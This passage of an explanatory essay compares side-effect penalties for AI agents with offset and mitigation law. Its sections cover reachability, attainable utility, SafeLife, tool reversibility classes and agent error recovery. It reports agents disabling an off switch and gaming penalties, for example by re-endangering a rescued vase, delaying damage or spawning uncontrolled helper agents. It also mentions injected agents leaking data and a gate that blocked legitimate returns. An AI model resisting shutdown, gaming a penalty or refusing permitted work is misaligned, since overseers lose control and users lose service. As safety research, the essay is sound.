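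Lindner and colleagues have three objections. A reward large enough to make the agent protect the result may also lead it to ignore harm that the result causes. Many tasks have no end point, since the agent earns rewards throughout. An agent that earns rewards for as long as it runs also has a reason to resist being switched off. They concluded in 2021 that the problem of offsetting was still unsolved and called for a new baseline.

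The designer can partly answer the last objection by crediting the agent for all the remaining steps at once if someone switches it off while the vase is safe. The agent then loses nothing by stopping, but the credit requires a forecast that the vase will stay safe.

Another proposal restarts the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward. After the rescue, the baseline begins from a world with a safe vase, so the agent has no motive to put the vase back in danger. The agent going to the store earns no reward until it arrives, so the baseline doesn't restart before then and the agent still has a reason to close the door. But after a restart, the penalty no longer counts whatever the agent broke on the way to the reward. The method also suits only tasks in which rewards are rare and mark finished work.

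English planning law contains something like the reward for lasting results. Under biodiversity net gain, most developers must raise the biodiversity value of the habitat on their site by at least 10% over its value before development, according to *BNG for TCPA developments*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The gain must last 30 years, according to Gowling WLG's *Biodiversity net gain*. Otherwise, a developer could plant trees and neglect them once the building was finished. The rule resembles a starting-state baseline with 10% added, so officials don't need to predict what would have happened to the land without the development.

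A developer could still lower the target by clearing the site before anyone surveys it. Under the Environment Act 2021, however, if unauthorised work since 30 January 2020 has reduced the site's value, officials use the value from before that work. Judge Murphy dealt with concealed changes similarly, by going back to an earlier date.

### Avoid, minimise, restore, offset

Environmental planners rank responses to harm in the mitigation hierarchy. A developer who wants to build a road across a marsh should first look for another route. If there isn't one, the developer should build a narrower road, or build outside the nesting season. The developer should then replant the damaged banks, and only after that create new marsh somewhere else. The Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 rules had a similar list, from avoiding an impact altogether to providing substitute resources.

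The order reflects how much can go wrong. Avoiding a harm leaves nothing to repair, while replanted banks may fail. A new marsh may also fail, and even if it thrives, it doesn't help the people and animals who depended on the old one.

A penalty that gives full credit for putting things right contains no such order. Suppose a robot loses 10 points for breaking a vase. It can walk round the vase at a cost of 2 points, break it and glue it at a cost of 1, or break it and leave a new one in another room at a cost of 0.5. With full credit for repair and compensation, the cheapest plan is to break the vase and leave the substitute. Partial credit restores the order:

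| Plan | Full credit | 80% for repair, 50% for compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Walk round the vase | 2 | 2 |
| Break it and glue it | 1 | 3 |
| Break it and leave a new one elsewhere | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The designer needs to know how good each remedy is. A deleted file that comes back intact from a backup might deserve almost full credit, but a glued vase doesn't. Partial credit also gives the robot only a preference for leaving the vase intact. If walking round the vase lost the robot 4 points, it would break the vase and glue it back together.

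England has recently relaxed its rule that developers must prefer habitat gains on their own site to gains elsewhere. Birketts' *New BNG Exemptions to apply from 6 August 2026* (2026) explains that smaller developments can now treat on-site gains and registered off-site gains as equally good. Sites of up to 0.2 hectares are also exempt from the net gain requirement unless the work harms priority habitat there, according to Defra's *Biodiversity net gain amendments and transitional arrangements published* (2026). CIEEM's *New BNG exemptions come into force amid mounting criticism of evidence base* (2026) reports that the government's independent advisers called the evidence behind the changes "not fit for purpose". The size limit has the same weakness as a threshold in a stepwise penalty, because small exempt effects can add up, and a hundred exempt sites can cover 20 hectares.

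### Substitutes that people accept

Like-for-like rules require a developer to replace what the development destroyed with more of the same kind, because a new pond, for example, doesn't replace an old wood. Victoria and New South Wales, which have Australia's longest-established offset schemes, both impose such a rule, according to the conservation charity FFI (2015).

Relative reachability applies a very strict version of this rule when it counts only losses. It compares the two worlds state by state and ignores gains, so a state the agent opens up never makes up for one it closes off.

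Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with empowerment, which measures an agent's overall control over its surroundings. Suppose the agent in the restaurant takes the sushi off the conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place, so that the sushi survives but the vase breaks. The agent may have as much overall control as before, so a penalty for lost empowerment could miss the broken vase.

The strict version can penalise a robot that breaks a plain office mug and buys an identical one, even though most owners would be satisfied. It does so only if the designer's description of the world distinguishes the two mugs. To apply a like-for-like rule sensibly, the designer needs to know which things people regard as interchangeable.

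English law supplies some of that information by listing habitats that ordinary substitutes can't replace. The government guidance *How to treat irreplaceable habitat for biodiversity net gain* covers habitat that can't be created, or would take a very long time to recover its normal function, because of its age, uniqueness, species diversity or rarity. *The Biodiversity Gain Requirements (Irreplaceable Habitat) Regulations 2024* list habitats including blanket bog, limestone pavements and woodland that has stood continuously since at least 1600. Since 2 November 2026 the guidance has also applied to new applications for nationally significant infrastructure projects. Defra's *Irreplaceable habitats and BNG* (2023) says that existing protections for these habitats still apply under net gain, so a developer can't avoid them by improving an ordinary field.

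A designer could copy this rule by giving an agent no credit for compensation when it destroys something on a list of irreplaceable things. The 15 years of family photographs that Claude Cowork deleted would belong on the list, since new photographs couldn't replace them. But the owner would have to supply the list, because the same make of cup may be worthless in a canteen and precious to someone who inherited it.

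### Losses before the repair

Repair rarely makes up for what was lost while the damage lasted. US law on oil spills therefore provides for both primary restoration, which returns resources to baseline, and compensatory restoration, which makes up for the interim loss. The compensation should, if possible, consist of resources of the same type and quality as those lost.

The spill in the previous section caused a loss of 780 bird-years over three years. A polluter could compensate with a nesting site that supports 60 extra birds a year for 13 years. Early repair would reduce the compensation needed but not eliminate it. If the polluter also restocks the colony so that it recovers one year sooner, that prevents the final year's shortfall of 120 bird-years and leaves 660 to make up, which takes the nesting site 11 years.

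Naiff and Goel describe an AI penalty that does wipe it out. At each step the agent pays for the change in its distance from the baseline:

$$\gamma\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}) - d(s_t;\, s'_t)$$

The agent is penalised when the gap grows and credited when it closes. If the gap is zero at the start, the discounted total after $T$ steps is $\gamma^T d(s_T;\, s'_T)$, which depends only on the final state. With the inaction baseline, the agent that closes the front door has its earlier penalty cancelled, as it should. But a robot could block a fire exit all day and have no total penalty if it moved away at the end. The agent would also put the rescued vase back on the belt, since doing so closes the gap.

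Penalising the deviation at every step is closer to spill law, because a robot that blocks the exit for an hour is penalised for the whole hour. But the penalties stop when the episode ends. Breaking a vase 18 steps before the end adds 18 points, while breaking it 2 steps before the end adds 2, so the agent has a reason to delay damage. A designer could add a final penalty for damage that will outlast the episode, but would have to estimate how long recovery will take.

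### Credits for losses that never happened

Compensation is worth something only if it wouldn't have happened anyway, a condition called additionality. Paying a landowner to leave a wood standing adds nothing if they were never going to fell it. To check additionality, you have to estimate what would have happened without the payment. Maron, Bull and colleagues ask in *Locking in loss*, "no net loss compared to what?" Many offset schemes assume that nature will keep declining, and they give credit for preventing some of that decline. Simmonds (2019) calls this "averted loss" offsetting.

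Suppose a developer clears 100 hectares of woodland and protects another 500, which were forecast to shrink by 20% over the next 20 years. Protection is credited with saving 100 hectares, so the scheme counts as no net loss. The woodland still falls from 600 hectares to 500, but that is the area forecast to remain with neither the development nor the protection. If the protected woodland would really have shrunk by only 5%, protection saved 25 hectares and the true net loss is 75. With an accurate forecast, the developer would have had to protect 2,000 hectares instead of 500, so the developer benefits greatly from a forecast that overstates the loss.

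Forecasting that the cleared land would have declined anyway also helps the developer. If 40 of the 100 hectares were expected to be lost, the developer has to make up for only 60. The region then ends up with 40 fewer hectares of trees, whether or not those trees were ever in danger. An assumed rate of decline "will become the reality", according to Pannell Discussions' *Environmental offsets 5* (2025). One response is to aim higher than no net loss, as South Australia does by seeking benefits 10% greater than the impacts.

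Gordon, Bull and colleagues (2015), in *Perverse incentives risk undermining biodiversity offset policies*, argue that even well-designed offset schemes could entrench or worsen the biodiversity decline they assume. This is one of four perverse incentives they identify. They reason about how people might respond to offsets, so they don't show how often people respond this way.

Researchers have measured the problem in forest carbon credits. Projects under the REDD+ scheme protect tropical forest and sell a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they claim to have kept out of the air. The number of credits depends on how far deforestation falls below a baseline predicted in advance.

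West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, examined 27 projects in six countries. For each site they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unprotected areas whose earlier deforestation matched the site's own, and compared deforestation in the two after the project began. Only 6 of the 26 sites with a usable comparison showed evidence of less deforestation than their controls. The 18 projects with enough published data to compare credits had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimated that 5.5 million of these, or 6.2%, represented real reductions.

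West and colleagues give three possible reasons for the inflated baselines, but their comparison can't distinguish between them. Developers may have extrapolated from alarming past trends, baselines usually stayed fixed for ten years while conditions changed, and some developers may have exaggerated on purpose to sell more credits.

The study drew a published rebuttal, *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023). Later studies have still found that projects were issued too many credits, though some have reported more favourable results. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, applied synthetic controls to 52 projects in 12 countries. They linked 35 million of 228 million credits to real reductions, according to Asianet Newsable's *Study reveals most forest-based carbon credits lack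 real climate impact*.

*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations covering 44 projects. The best estimates show less deforestation than in the controls at 36 of the projects, but the difference was statistically significant at only 12. Together the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). Without the nine biggest issuers of credits, the ratio was about 4.

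Swinfield and colleagues also looked for causes of the excess. Project developers had chosen "reference areas" to show what would happen without protection. In the 17 projects with maps, these areas were easier to reach and had less forest than the projects. For one Peruvian project, the average travel time to the nearest healthcare, a stand-in for access to towns and markets, was 13.8 hours from the reference area and 25.5 hours from the project. The choice of reference area accounted for roughly 57% of the excess in these 17 projects and the forecasting models for about 78%. The shares exceed 100% because differences in satellite data had the opposite effect. The split is very uncertain because there were so few projects.

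Swinfield and colleagues found that, inside the project areas, the global satellite map showed at least as much deforestation as the projects' own maps. Defenders of the credits had argued that global maps miss deforestation that the projects' maps detect. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) found that the 23 projects they could compare had claimed 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as the researchers estimated. Another defence is that outside researchers overlook local threats that led people to set up projects where they did, so the team tested how strong such a hidden influence would have to be to explain the gap. Even if it were three times as strong as the strongest known influence, which was usually how easily people can reach the forest, 6 of the 23 projects would still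 have inflated claims.

These four studies share data and some authors, so they don't independently confirm one another, and nobody can observe the forest that would have stood without a project. A few projects claimed too little. But most of the errors favoured developers financially, and developers could choose among several approved methods. Swinfield and colleagues found that, for most projects, another approved method or different settings could have given a more credible figure. This is good evidence of a faulty incentive, but it doesn't prove that any particular developer cheated.

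### A forecast the agent can't choose

An AI agent can benefit from a gloomy forecast in the same way as a seller of carbon credits. Suppose the penalty for breaking a vase is 10 points, and the baseline comes from a model that predicts a 90% chance of the vase breaking anyway. An agent that breaks the vase is then penalised only 1 point, because it has raised the chance of breakage from 90% to 100%. If the model is trained on the same rewards as the agent, training will favour forecasts that the damage would happen anyway. An operator can get the same result without such training by choosing, from several models, the one that gives the lowest penalty.

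Under newer carbon rules, an independent body, rather than the project, forecasts deforestation using the average across a whole region over the previous five or six years. Swinfield and colleagues welcome the change but doubt that it is enough, because past deforestation is a poor predictor of future deforestation and regions may join just when they expect deforestation to fall. They would issue credits only after comparing the protected forest with similar unprotected forest over the same period.

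The AI equivalent would be to have someone other than the operator supply the baseline model, and to settle the penalty later by comparing the outcome with similar buildings that have no agent. West and colleagues warn that the people running a project could damage its control areas to make the project look better. An agent could do the same to the comparison buildings, so it should have no access to them.

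A simple version of additionality also removes much of the incentive to game the credit. The agent gets credit only for reducing damage it has already been penalised for, never for preventing losses that somebody else would have caused, so it can't gain by inventing a threat and averting it.

A designer could combine these rules in one charge per step:

$$\beta \sum_i w_i \,\big(D_i - c_i K_i\big), \qquad 0 \le K_i \le D_i$$

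Here $D_i$ is the damage of type $i$ that the agent has caused and not yet repaired, measured against the inaction baseline, and $w_i$ is its importance. $K_i$ is the compensation of the same type that someone has checked. The factor $c_i$ is the share of that compensation that counts, from 0 to 1, and is 0 for anything irreplaceable. Gains don't enter the sum, so the agent that rescues the vase incurs no penalty and has no reason to put it back. The agent that leaves the front door open incurs a penalty for as long as the vase stays broken.

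The penalty still fails when the result people want counts as damage. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete an outdated web page. Without the agent, the page would have stayed online, so its absence counts as a loss. Once the agent has received its reward, it can stop the penalty by restoring the page from a backup. To prevent this, the designer has to exempt the deletion, which requires a list of the changes the user asked for, like the lists in SABench.

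Old mistakes need a different exemption. If an agent put up a shelf in the wrong room last year and a tenant has since filled it with books, taking it down would do new harm. The penalty should stop once the people affected have accepted the shelf. To know whether they have, the agent must either ask the tenant or have a record of accepted changes, which the law's last uncontested baseline also requires.

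## How can a machine tell that a change cannot be undone?

Credit for repair makes sense only where repair is possible. An agent can mop up spilled coffee but can't restore a broken vase, so a penalty should treat the two differently. People know the difference from experience, but an agent must either calculate it or rely on a person's label on the action. Research on small simulated worlds has mostly used calculation, while much of the 2026 work on software agents uses labels.

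### Getting back to where things were

Krakovna and colleagues build their measures on reachability. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$ when it follows policy $\pi$, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over chance, and $\max$ means that the best policy is used. The reachability discount $\gamma_r$ is above 0 and at most 1. If a robot needs three steps to put a chair back and $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, the reachability of the old arrangement is $0.99^3$, or about 0.97. If the robot can never restore the arrangement, the reachability is 0. When $\gamma_r$ is 1, the number of steps no longer matters, and $R$ is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach $y$ from $x$.

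The agents in these experiments learned reachability from experience. They began by assuming that no state led to any other and added a route each time they saw one state follow another. An agent therefore treated a change as irreversible until it had seen a way back, which is cautious. But it also received no penalty for destroying a possibility it had not yet discovered.

Unreachability, the simplest deviation measure, shows how hard it is to get from the present state $s_t$ to the baseline $s'_t$:

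$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

The moved chair scores about 0.03, or 0 without discounting, and a broken vase scores 1.

In the Box environment, the unreachability measure penalizes a reversible change as much as an irreversible one. An agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every move, and a box stands in its way. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer path pushes the box to the right, and the agent can push it back later. But the agent then ends up on the other side of the box, so even the longer path never restores the exact starting state. Unreachability is therefore 1 on both paths, and the agent takes the shorter one. It scored 0 with all three baselines, the same as an agent with no penalty.

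### Three vases

Relative reachability replaces the single question of whether the agent can get back to the baseline with a count over every state:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; x_i) - R(s_t; x_i)\big)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_m$ are all the possible states. The formula measures how much harder each state has become to reach than it would be from the baseline, counts states that have become easier to reach as zero, and averages the results. Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it gets a higher penalty than pushing the box to the right. Agents with this penalty took the longer path and came close to the best possible score with every baseline.

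Suppose a room holds three vases that the agent can break but nobody can mend. If a state records only which vases are whole, there are $2^3 = 8$ states. While all three vases are whole, the agent can reach all eight. Once it has broken one, it can reach only the four states in which that vase is broken. After breaking two it can reach two states, and after breaking all three it can reach one.

Without discounting, and with the baseline fixed at three whole vases, the unreachability penalty is 1 whether one, two or three vases break. The relative reachability penalty is 0.5 after one breakage, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. It grows with the damage, but each breakage adds less than the one before.

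After $k$ breakages the penalty is $1 - 2^{-k}$. In a room with 100 vases, the first ten breakages bring the penalty to 0.999, and the other 90 together add less than 0.001. Relative reachability therefore penalizes two broken vases noticeably more than one, but a hundred barely more than ten, which is a milder form of the flaw it was meant to fix. Most owners would want each further breakage to add more to the penalty, since losing the last survivor of a set is usually the worst loss. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of the Columbia River salmon, treating each further loss as more serious because the fish were already scarce.

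Attainable utility, which Turner and colleagues introduced, replaces states with goals:

$$d_{AU} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} \big|V_j(s_t) - V_j(s'_t)\big|$$

The designer supplies $q$ auxiliary rewards, which are goals the agent isn't pursuing. $V_j(s)$ is the most reward the agent could collect from state $s$ onwards if it pursued the $j$th one. The penalty is the average change in how well the agent could pursue these goals. Relative reachability is roughly a special case that uses one auxiliary reward for being in each state and counts only decreases.

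The penalty for breaking each vase depends on which goals the designer picks. If there are three goals, one for keeping each vase whole, and an attainable goal is worth 1, each breakage adds a penalty of 1/3. Turner and colleagues instead drew goals at random, giving every state a value between 0 and 1. An agent with such a goal would go to the best state it could still reach and stay there. If travel time hardly matters, the best of $n$ random values averages $n/(n+1)$, so the average attainable value falls from 8/9 to 4/5, 2/3 and then 1/2 as the vases break.

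| Added by breaking | First vase | Second vase | Third vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative reachability | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Attainable utility, one goal per vase | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Attainable utility, random goals | 0.089 | 0.133 | 0.167 |

With random goals, breaking the last vase causes the greatest loss, because losing four of eight options still leaves a good choice, while losing one of two often doesn't.

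In a small world where an agent could wedge a crate in a corner, Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough to keep the agent from doing so. They infer that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together, because a jammed crate or a broken machine gets in the way of many plans at once.

Another weakness of counting states is that the result depends on how finely the designer describes the world. If the description of a room records only whether its single vase is whole or broken, breaking the vase removes one of two states, and the penalty is 0.5. If the description also records which of ten places the whole vase stands in, breaking it removes ten of eleven states, and the penalty is 0.91. Breaking a cheap ornament with a detailed description can therefore incur a larger penalty than breaking an heirloom with a short one. Krakovna and colleagues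 suggest giving some states more weight than others, which means deciding what each state is worth.

### Losses, gains and the off switch

A designer can apply either measure to decreases only or to every change. Turner and colleagues count increases too, so that the penalty covers an agent that avoids shutdown, although few people mind an agent becoming better able to do what they want. Suppose the agent will be off one step from now unless it disables a switch. In the baseline it is off and can achieve nothing. If it disables the switch, it can achieve much more than in the baseline, so a penalty that counts only decreases is zero, while one that counts every change is large.

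Krakovna and colleagues tested both versions in a world with such a switch. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch if their relative reachability or attainable utility penalty counted only decreases, and left it alone if the penalty counted every change. With the starting-state baseline, no agent disabled it, probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. The results also depended on how the simulation represented shutdown. The difference between the penalties appeared in this world, where being switched off ended the episode, but not in another test world, where an interrupted agent was merely stuck in place. The experiment supports the reasoning about decreases, but it doesn't show that counting every change makes agents accept shutdown in general.

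Counting every change also discourages useful work, as it did with the rescued vase.

Naiff and Goel describe a way around the rule against gains. Both measures record only what the agent itself could do, so an agent could build a second agent that it doesn't control and leave it to gather resources. The first agent's own abilities barely change, so its penalty stays low. This doesn't work against a rule on losses, because a second agent outside the first agent's control doesn't give back what the first has lost.

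A relative reachability penalty can also leave out losses to other people. Suppose a robot locks every office door and keeps the only key. It can still enter every room and unlock the doors at any time, so its penalty is zero if there is no discounting. No one else in the building can reverse the change while the robot keeps the key.

### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Relative reachability in its exact form requires computing how reachable every state is from every other. Three vases give 64 pairs of states, while 30 vases give more than a billion states and more than a billion billion pairs. Attainable utility scales better because it needs only one value estimate per goal.

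Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game whose levels can have billions of states. The game adds an agent to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) had introduced the game in *SafeLife 1.0* as a benchmark for side effects, and thought that neither relative reachability nor attainable utility was ready for large, changing environments.

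The agent earned points for building grey patterns or removing red ones. It earned nothing for green patterns, and could wreck them just by walking past. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with those that would have been there if the game had run without the agent.

They used a single auxiliary goal, which no person had chosen. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. That number became the goal. A second network then learned how well the agent could pursue it, and the penalty discouraged changes in that ability. The table compares the result with an agent that had the same learning algorithm and no penalty:

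| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

An agent given a cruder penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the start of the level, often did less damage in the three static tasks but earned less reward. Where new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. One would expect this of a starting-state baseline in a world that changes by itself.

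The SafeLife results are encouraging, but the agents played the same levels they had trained on, and performance varied with the set of levels. A somewhat heavier penalty made the agent more timid, and a still heavier one made it stop moving. More goals had helped in the small gridworlds, but in SafeLife using four or eight worked worse than using one, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why.

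*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the formula to language models. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent works.

A system can also learn which changes are reversible from the order of its observations, without listing every state. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions earlier research that took this approach. In recordings of a kitchen, a whole cup often appears before a broken one and never after it, while a chair moves back and forth. If a system can reliably guess which of two scenes came first, it has probably found a change that doesn't reverse. But it learns only from what people happen to do, so if nobody in an office ever deletes old files, saving a file will look irreversible even though the file could be deleted.

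### Five classes for software tools

No designer can list the states of a company's email, databases and payment systems. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, instead give each software tool a class according to what would follow if the call succeeded as requested:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
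| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or spend from an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without permission |

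A change can be undone exactly only if three conditions hold. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Suppose an agent raises the wrong employee's salary in a payroll system. A log may show the old figure, which meets the first condition, but the agent may lack permission to lower a salary, and the bank may already have paid the new amount.

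In theory, reachability covers all of this. A complete description of the world would include what people have read and which permissions the agent holds, so once a customer had seen a message, the world could never return to a state in which nobody had. But no real description is that complete, and the three conditions help designers notice what they are likely to leave out.

Preparation can also change the class. If a deployment saves a copy of a private file before the agent edits it, and confirms that the copy exists, the edit can count as R1. If the copying fails, the edit goes back to its original class. A backup cannot change the class of a disclosure.

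The agent's earlier actions can also raise an action's class. Fetching a web page is normally harmless, but an agent that has just read private data could leak it in the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats such a request as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs in which attackers had misled an agent, including 29 where they could trace the attack to a particular action. This rule would have paused all 29, while a rule that paused only changes to data would have paused 18. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have required nine more approvals than the simpler rule's 1,895. The difference on attacks comes entirely from treating web requests as possible leaks. Nobody reran the agents to see what they would have done after a pause.

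The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to software. It puts 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change something are in R4, the irreversible class. The labels are drafts written with AI assistance, and the counts don't reflect how often agents use each tool.

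Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The review was not independent, because Sufi is a co-author, saw an AI system's suggestions and approved 139 of the ratings in batches. The result is closer to an agreement rate between two AI-assisted passes over the same tools than to an error rate.

The disagreement was greatest over exact restoration. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry puts in R1, yet only two of the 148 ratings were R1. Waghmare and Sufi trace many of the differences to assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. A tool's class therefore depends partly on the office where it is installed.

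### When undoing destroys later work

Even a perfect copy of the earlier state can be the wrong thing to restore. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's edit to a file followed by a legitimate edit to another paragraph, then tried three ways of undoing the agent's change:

- Putting back the saved copy restored the original file exactly and erased the later work.
- A cautious procedure noticed that the file had changed again and left it alone, with both edits in place.
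- A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the other one.

Each result held for all four test files. When both edits touched the same line, the merge also stopped and left the file unchanged.

In the terms used for AI penalties, the saved copy is the starting-state baseline. The merge estimates the inaction baseline, which is the file as it would be if the colleague had worked on it and the agent had not. A penalty based on the starting state would reward the agent for deleting the colleague's paragraph.

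The same thing happened with other software. In a database, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but destroyed that person's row. In Git, which programmers use to record versions of their code, the agent made a change and a colleague then made another. A standard undo command removed the colleague's change from the current version and left the agent's in place. Closing a browser tab was even harder to classify. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text in a richer editor.

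Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to expose problems, and used artificial files that nobody else was editing during the recovery. The tests show that restoration can go wrong in these ways, but not how often. They also show that whether an edit is reversible depends on when the agent tries to undo it. An edit that the agent can safely undo at noon may be harmful to undo at one o'clock, after other people have built on it.

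### Searching for an inverse

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a gate that looks for a way back before the agent acts. For each kind of task, a person writes down how every tool that changes something relates to other tools. There are five possible relations:

1. Another tool exactly reverses the action.
2. Another tool reverses it within stated limits.
3. Another tool partly makes up for it, with a known loss.
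4. The action uses something up for good.
5. The action has effects outside the system.

When the agent proposes an action, POLAR checks the current data and tries to assemble a sequence $\pi$ of steps that would undo it. Each step $u$ gets a score $\phi(u)$ from 0 to 1, and the sequence is only as good as its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

An exact inverse's score is its author's confidence in it. For partial compensation, the score is that confidence multiplied by the share of value recovered. With a confidence of 0.9, a cancellation that loses 10% of the value scores 0.81 and passes the threshold of 0.80, while one that loses 15% scores 0.765, so POLAR blocks the action. Actions with the fourth or fifth relation score 0. POLAR never runs the undo sequence to check whether it works.

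Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six language models. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On shop tasks, the score of gpt-oss-120B, one of the larger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Like a flat prohibition, the gate does not allow for good reasons, and the action POLAR most often stopped this model from taking was returning delivered goods, which customers may properly request.

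The search for inverses may not have helped even with the airline. None of the airline's tools had an exact inverse, so when Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses, the gate refused nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full search. A rule that refused every change might have done as well. Task scores also don't measure how much harm a gate prevents.

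In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) consider users who change their minds while an agent is working. They sort actions into four classes: idempotent (which they use to mean leaving the outside world unchanged), reversible, compensable and irreversible. Their reversibility ratio is the share of available tools that fall into the first two classes, so a task with 12 tools, 9 of them idempotent or reversible, has a ratio of 0.75. They argue that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the user's new wishes, no planning can avoid the need to compensate for it, and that after a conflicting irreversible action, nothing can fully satisfy the new request.

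Both conclusions follow from the definitions. The ratio is less informative than it looks, because it counts tools rather than how often the agent uses them. An agent with one irreversible tool could never call it or could call it at every step.

The classes help an agent decide how much work to discard. Zhai and colleagues' method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request and reworks the task from there. In tests with the model DeepSeek-V3, its results were about as good as those from starting again (3.07 out of 5, against 3.17), but it discarded 0.78 completed steps per run instead of 11.41. The tools were simulated and already labelled with their classes, so the tests assume that someone has labelled every action correctly.

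That assumption matters, because the three schemes disagree about one of the commonest things an agent does. Here are their definitions applied to five actions:

| Action | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a private file | R0 | No check needed | Idempotent |
| Create a private file | R1 | Exact inverse | Reversible |
| Book a ticket with a cancellation fee | R2 | Partial compensation | Compensable |
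| Email a customer | R4 | Score of 0 | Compensable |
| Delete the only copy of a file | R4 | Score of 0 | Irreversible |

Zhai and colleagues count an email to a customer as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat it as irreversible because nobody can change the fact that the customer has read it. Each view is reasonable for some emails. A correction is enough if the agent gave the wrong time for a meeting, but not if it sent one patient's medical records to another. A single label for the email tool can't separate these cases, because they differ in whether a later remedy would be good enough. Courts ask the same question when they decide whether harm is irreparable.

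### A way back that the agent doesn't find

The reachability formula takes the maximum over all policies, so a change counts as reversible if the best possible agent could reverse it. This assumption is generous, because the agent that made the mistake may be much worse at reversing it.

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, collected 129 errors that language-model agents had made while using simulated software. They restored the software to its state just after each error and had other models carry on from there, but first they tried to establish whether each error could be fixed. They fixed 57 of the errors themselves, and for 15 they proved from the software's code that no available operation could put things right. They couldn't settle the remaining 57, or 44%, even though the simulation was small and they had all of its code. A designer who has to label a real company's tools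 has much less information.

The models then had to correct the error without damaging anything else, finish the task, and tell the simulated user, if there was one, what had happened. GPT-6.1-sol, the best of 12 models, did all this in 16% of cases without help and in 27% with repair guidance. These figures include the errors that nobody could fix, but no model succeeded in any run on 12 of the 57 errors with a proven fix, even with a repair plan. Telling most models that they had made a mistake, or even where, made little difference.

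In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they deliberately introduced faults. Agents completed 84% of tasks under normal conditions but recovered fully from the faults only 39% of the time. Dokme and colleagues describe these faults as missing confirmations, which leave an agent unsure whether its last change went through.

A penalty that ignores reversible changes assumes that the agent can reverse them, which current agents often can't. One remedy is to calculate reachability from the agent's own record instead of from the best possible policy. If an agent corrected a certain kind of error in three trials out of ten, the reachability of the earlier state would be 0.3 instead of 1, and the penalty for the error would rise.

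Repair also has to be possible by the time someone notices the error. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 of the recorded runs state by state to find when the error became impossible to fix. In 14, it was still fixable at the end of the run. In nine, they could identify the exact moment it became unfixable, which was always the mistaken action itself, so an agent that checked its work immediately afterwards would have been too late.

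## When does the law treat harm as irreparable or irreversible?

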